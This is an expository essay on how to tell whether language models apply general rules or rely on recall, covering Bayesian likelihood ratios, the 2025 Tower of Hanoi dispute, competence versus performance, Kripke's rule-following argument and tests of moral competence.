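A success is evidence of rule use only if it would be less likely under recall. Bayes' theorem makes this exact. As Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, explain, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is proportional to its earlier probability times the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. Dividing the formula for rule use by the formula for recall gives

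odds of rule use after the test = odds before the test × P(result if the model uses the rule) / P(result if it relies on recall).

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 3 triples them. The chances of success in the next table are invented to illustrate the calculation. The last two columns assume that rule use and recall were equally likely before the test.

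| Test | Chance of success with the rule | Chance of success with recall | Success multiplies the odds by | Failure multiplies the odds by | Probability of rule use after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-structure version | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.3 | 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33 | 56% | 25% |
| Structurally novel task | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6/0.2 = 3 | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 | 75% | 33% |
| Conflict task | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6/0.05 = 12 | 0.4/0.95 ≈ 0.42 | 92% | 30% |

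With these figures, a conflict task is the best way to establish generalisation, because recall almost never produces a success there. A test meant to refute a claim of generalisation should begin with the same-structure version, which is the mildest change. Failure there is the most damaging because a model that uses the rule should rarely fail.

Control conditions make failures more informative. Suppose that models using the rule fail the conflict task mostly because they misread the instructions, and that a control identifies the models that misread them. With those models excluded, a model using the rule might succeed with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6. If a model not using the rule succeeds with probability 0.05, a failure would then multiply the odds that a model uses the rule by 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, and a success would multiply them by 0.9/0.05, or 18.

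If developers train models on many altered puzzles, success on such puzzles becomes weaker evidence of generalisation. Recall might then succeed half the time instead of one time in twenty. A success would multiply the odds by only 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, less than a success on the same-structure version does in the table.

Nobody knows these chances exactly, but researchers can estimate some of them. Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the Alice template. Even if the model was relying on recall, its chance of success on versions that fitted the template was evidently close to 1, so another success on one of them was almost no evidence that it had learned a rule. The calculation also allows for only two explanations, whereas a model may use a mixture of heuristics that works on some inputs and not on others.

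### Why several designs beat many items

Ten successes on same-structure items can be no stronger evidence than one, because items from one template are not independent. Suppose that recall has a 0.7 chance of success because there is a 0.7 chance that the model has stored the template. A model that has stored it will solve all ten items, so the chance of ten successes is still 0.7. If a model that uses the rule also tends to solve all or none, its chance stays at 0.9, and ten successes multiply the odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, just as one success would. If the items were independent, ten successes would multiply the odds by (0.9/0.7)¹⁰, or about 12, as much as one success on the conflict task.

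Extra items reduce the effect of chance on a score and can reveal that a model succeeds only with certain numbers, but they can't reveal a weakness that all the items share. One success on each of the three designs would multiply the odds by 1.3 × 3 × 12, or about 46, and raise the probability of rule use from 50 to 98 per cent. For addition, the three tests might use long new sums, the invented operation that reverses a number before adding, and the prompt in which "+" means multiply. A stored template for ordinary sums would help only with the first test.

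This multiplication assumes that the tests fail for separate reasons. Suppose a model knows the rule but has a 0.4 chance of losing track of long instructions, which would make it fail both the novel task and the conflict task. A model that relies on recall has a 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 chance of failing both. If the rule-using model's failures were independent, two failures would multiply the odds that the model uses the rule rather than recall by 0.16/0.76, or about 0.21. With one shared cause, they multiply those odds by 0.4/0.76, or about 0.53, so the second failure adds almost no evidence.

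Successes can also have a shared cause, because a developer who knows all three designs can generate practice items for each. Running the tests in different formats and harnesses helps rule out a shared cause of failure, but only knowledge of the training data, or a design the developer did not foresee, helps rule out practice as the cause of success.

### Failures on the Tower of Hanoi

Researchers at Apple and their critics disagreed in 2025 about whether language models failed on a set of puzzles because they lacked an ability or because of other limits. The Apple researchers, Shojaee and colleagues, used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves,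 which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also present.

Shojaee and colleagues tested models with extended reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Accuracy collapsed to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

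Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. One model had stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution, writing that the pattern continues and "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Long answers also leave more room for small errors. At about 10 tokens per move, eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and a model that gets 99.9 per cent of tokens right would produce a perfect list only about 8 per cent of the time. The most serious objection was that Shojaee and colleagues had included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, and had counted them as failures. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs when the boat holds three people.

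Shojaee and colleagues answered in a revised version of their paper. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. Together, the two groups checked most of the suspected side limits.

| Possible cause of failure | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is too long to fit | Find the first wrong move | With eight disks, it came at around move 40 of 255 |
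| Random choice among likely tokens causes slips | Make DeepSeek-R1 always choose the likeliest token | It collapsed at eight disks, one disk earlier than with random choice |
| The model does not know the method | Put the algorithm in the prompt | Accuracy collapsed at about the same size |
| The model cannot manage the whole list at once | Ask Gemini for a few moves at a time | It still failed from about eight disks |
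| The puzzle has no solution | Use only solvable River Crossing puzzles | Gemini solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs |

Output length therefore does not explain the Hanoi failures. *BeyondBench* (2025) records a similar case in Qwen3-4B, a small model without extended reasoning. On a seven-disk puzzle that needs 127 moves, it made 22 correct moves and then put disk 5 on top of disk 3. It made further invalid moves and, at move 63, output that the puzzle was solved.

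Slips are harder to rule out, because a model that always chooses the likeliest token can still choose wrongly. Comparing puzzle sizes gives better evidence. In the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for 10, so a model that applied one procedure and slipped at a steady rate should get about equally far in both. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, so it evidently did not apply its method consistently across sizes.

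The River Crossing results are different. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and pointed out that most of their models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. Gemini solved that puzzle easily and had real trouble only with four or five pairs and a boat for three. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs, which take 197 crossings but hardly any search. The boat in those puzzles holds four people, so two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same two steps can repeat until everyone is over. This success shows that Gemini could carry out a long, simple procedure without an error.

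Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did so with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. With this design, the models don't have to list 32,767 moves, but they could recall a correct program from memory, because programs for this puzzle are a standard exercise and, as Shojaee and colleagues note, probably appear in the training data.

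The failures show that these models, all from 2025 or earlier, could not reliably carry out a long procedure without outside aids, but not that they solved the smaller puzzles from memory. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing was harder than Hanoi partly because large versions of it are rarer on the web, but they did not test this.

### Judging models by human conditions

Psychologists have long separated competence, the underlying ability, from performance, its expression on a particular occasion. A student may perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite having it because of panic. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) observe that researchers consider both possibilities when they test people, but mostly just the first when they test models. These researchers doubt that a model's successes show competence,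 but accept its failures as evidence that it lacks competence.

They describe three kinds of limit, separate from the ability itself, that can hide it. The first is an extra demand of the test. For example, a model can show that it tracks grammar by giving "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied". Asking the model to choose the better sentence by replying 1 or 2 also requires an explicit judgement, and models often do worse on that version. The second is a limit on computation, as when a model must answer at once but would succeed if it could write out its steps. The third is interference from another process, as in the small network whose memorised sums hid the general procedure it had already learned.

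Comparisons between people and models are misleading when the two are tested under different conditions. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The dispute over scrambled alphabets has the same problem, because people could look back at the printed alphabet, while GPT-4 had to keep track of positions without running code.

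People also tend to get credit for an ability despite their slips. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect scores from models while ignoring human mistakes. If researchers excuse human errors because of limits outside the ability being tested, they should at least look for such limits in models. If they count human errors, they should compare models with people's actual scores under matched conditions.

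Millière and Rathkopf describe a second bias, dismissing a model's method because people don't use it. The network that added numbers by rotating a dial used a procedure that no child learns, but it worked for every pair of numbers. A table of stored sums fails their test because it does not extend to new sums. This sensible standard also applies to mixtures of heuristics, which should be judged by the range of numbers on which they fail rather than by their unfamiliarity.

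The defence is open to abuse, because a determined supporter can find a side limit behind almost any failure. Millière and Rathkopf require that the extra demand lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. Researchers can test the first condition by removing the demand and trying again, as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did when they asked for a few moves at a time. The second condition is a matter of judgement, and the two sides of the alphabet dispute disagreed mainly about whether counting positions is separate from analogy.

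Researchers could use interference to explain away every failure on a conflict task, since these tasks are built to make a habit compete with a rule. A model that explains riddles correctly but finds a trick where there is none may well be able to understand the altered question, but anyone who relies on its answer will still be misled. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance whether a test is meant to measure what a model can do or what it will do.

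*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also makes the point that neither one success nor one failure settles whether a model has an ability. A more radical argument is that no number of successes would be enough to show that it does.

### Why no finite test proves a rule

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, take this argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. In Kripke's example, somebody who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they had always meant another operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise, so the answer should be 5. All the person's earlier sums fit both operations, so nothing in their past use of "plus" shows which one they meant.

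For a language model, the training data is the history of past use. A test adds only a finite number of cases. Testing 68 + 57 would distinguish plus from this version of quus, but a version that differs from addition only above a million would still fit the results. When two rules give the same answer to a sum, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so testing any number of such sums does not change the odds between them.

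One reply is that the person has a disposition to add, which already covers new numbers. Barman and colleagues answer that this raises the same question again, because the person's past behaviour also fits a disposition to quadd. Another reply is to build a preference for the right rule into the model. Barman and colleagues point out that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle run any computable procedure, but that this does not show they will learn one from examples. Kripke's own answer was that a community of speakers corrects its members. A model under test is scored only against a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements.

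The argument applies equally to people and models, so it cannot show that people follow rules and models do not. It also concerns proof, and evidence can be strong without being proof. Most people would prefer plus to quus before seeing any test, because quus needs an arbitrary exception. Training can create a similar preference, as weight decay did when it favoured one compact procedure over thousands of stored sums.

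The sceptic's example is more plausible for neural networks than it sounds. Barman and colleagues report that models trained on addition were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths seen in training, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six methods for helping models with longer numbers mostly raised the length at which accuracy collapsed but did not prevent the collapse.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) describe an even simpler case, a network of ten units trained to square numbers between −1 and 4. A network of this type can only join straight lines, but it follows the curve closely within that range, with an error of at most 0.27. Outside the range, its last line continues straight while the true curve bends away. A test between −1 and 4 would therefore give the network a good score without showing how it does at 10. Rocha and colleagues conclude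 that a model generalises beyond its training range only if it computes something with the same structure as the real rule. This network fits that conclusion well, though a model can be close enough for practical purposes without being exact.

#### Testing the parts of rule use separately

Barman and colleagues propose to test separately whether a model can form a general rule, apply it to new values and keep applying it to its own results. They used 214 problems from GSM8K, each paired with a problem of the same structure. In one problem, Janet has 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*. It then had to apply its own formula to the paired problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

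| Model | Solving the second problem directly (per cent) | Solving it with its own formula (per cent) | With its own formula and much larger numbers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6 | 86.9 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |

An ordinary benchmark would rate the two models as nearly equal, but the second column shows that the smaller one was much worse at writing and using a general formula. The third column is harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B wrote the right formula for 191 problems and got the right result for 181 of them with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with large ones. It had the right formula in both conditions, so many of the extra errors were probably ordinary mistakes in multiplying large numbers. Giving the model a calculator would have been a useful control.

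To test repeated application, the prompt gave a step-by-step procedure for adding two numbers, starting from their last digits, and the model had to write down the state after every step. With five-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right but listed the states correctly for only 24 of those. With 35-digit numbers, it got 39 right.

Qwen3-32B did not carry out the stated procedure faultlessly for the other 66 sums it got right. These sums do not show that it recalled the answers, since there are billions of pairs of five-digit numbers. It may have added in a way it already knew and filled in the states carelessly. The result is good evidence that a correct answer does not prove that a model followed the rule it was given, but it does not establish that the model followed no rule.

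These tests are finite too, so they do not answer Kripke's sceptic, but they have the practical advantage of showing which part of rule use fails. The models were open and fairly small. The problems supplied the variables, so the tests did not cover the harder task of deciding what to generalise over.

### Moral advice from models

The difference between a good test record and a general ability matters when a model is used on cases that no test has covered. Moral advice is one example. Studies have found that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a person's, even to that of The New York Times' Ethicist column, according to the UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site.

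Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues argue in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, February 2026) that current tests cannot justify trust in a model's moral competence. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. A model may imitate moral reasoning without this competence, which they call the facsimile problem. If a hospital used a model to help allocate organs for transplant, competence would be the best evidence that the model would also handle unusual patients well.

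The roadmap calls for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. An adversarial question should be absent from the training data, and a model should not be able to answer it correctly by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. Few texts can have discussed such a case, so a memorised verdict is unlikely to fit it.

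A success on such a question would be strong evidence, but a failure could have many causes. Varying one detail at a time is more informative. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually acceptable when the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A model with a stored verdict that lying is wrong would correctly ignore the day but would also ignore the party. A model that reacted to every change would respond to the party but might also change its verdict with the day. To pass both tests, a model must respond to the party and ignore the day.

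The form of the question should not change a model's answer either. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Millière and Rathkopf might count one of these formats as an extra demand, but when neither answer is obviously the model's real judgement, the contradiction is a reason not to rely on its advice.

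Existing tests also make the model's task easier by showing it which facts matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that the scenarios are prepackaged, so the morally important features already stand out. A person who asks for advice may mention the important fact among irrelevant ones, or leave it out. The car-wash question showed that a model can miss an unstated requirement even when it is obvious to people.

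Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests mainly check whether models match human judgements, and so may not assess moral reasoning adequately. Grading the written reasoning as well would help detect poor arguments, but it would not show what produced the verdict.

Most of the other designs depend on an agreed answer, which moral questions lack. Values differ between cultures, and Haas and colleagues suggest that tests may have to differ as well. Joshua May, a co-author, does not believe that current systems are morally competent, but by the paper's argument no existing test can settle this. Future tests could still check for consistency where people disagree about the verdict, by measuring whether a model's answer changes for reasons that the community in question considers relevant.
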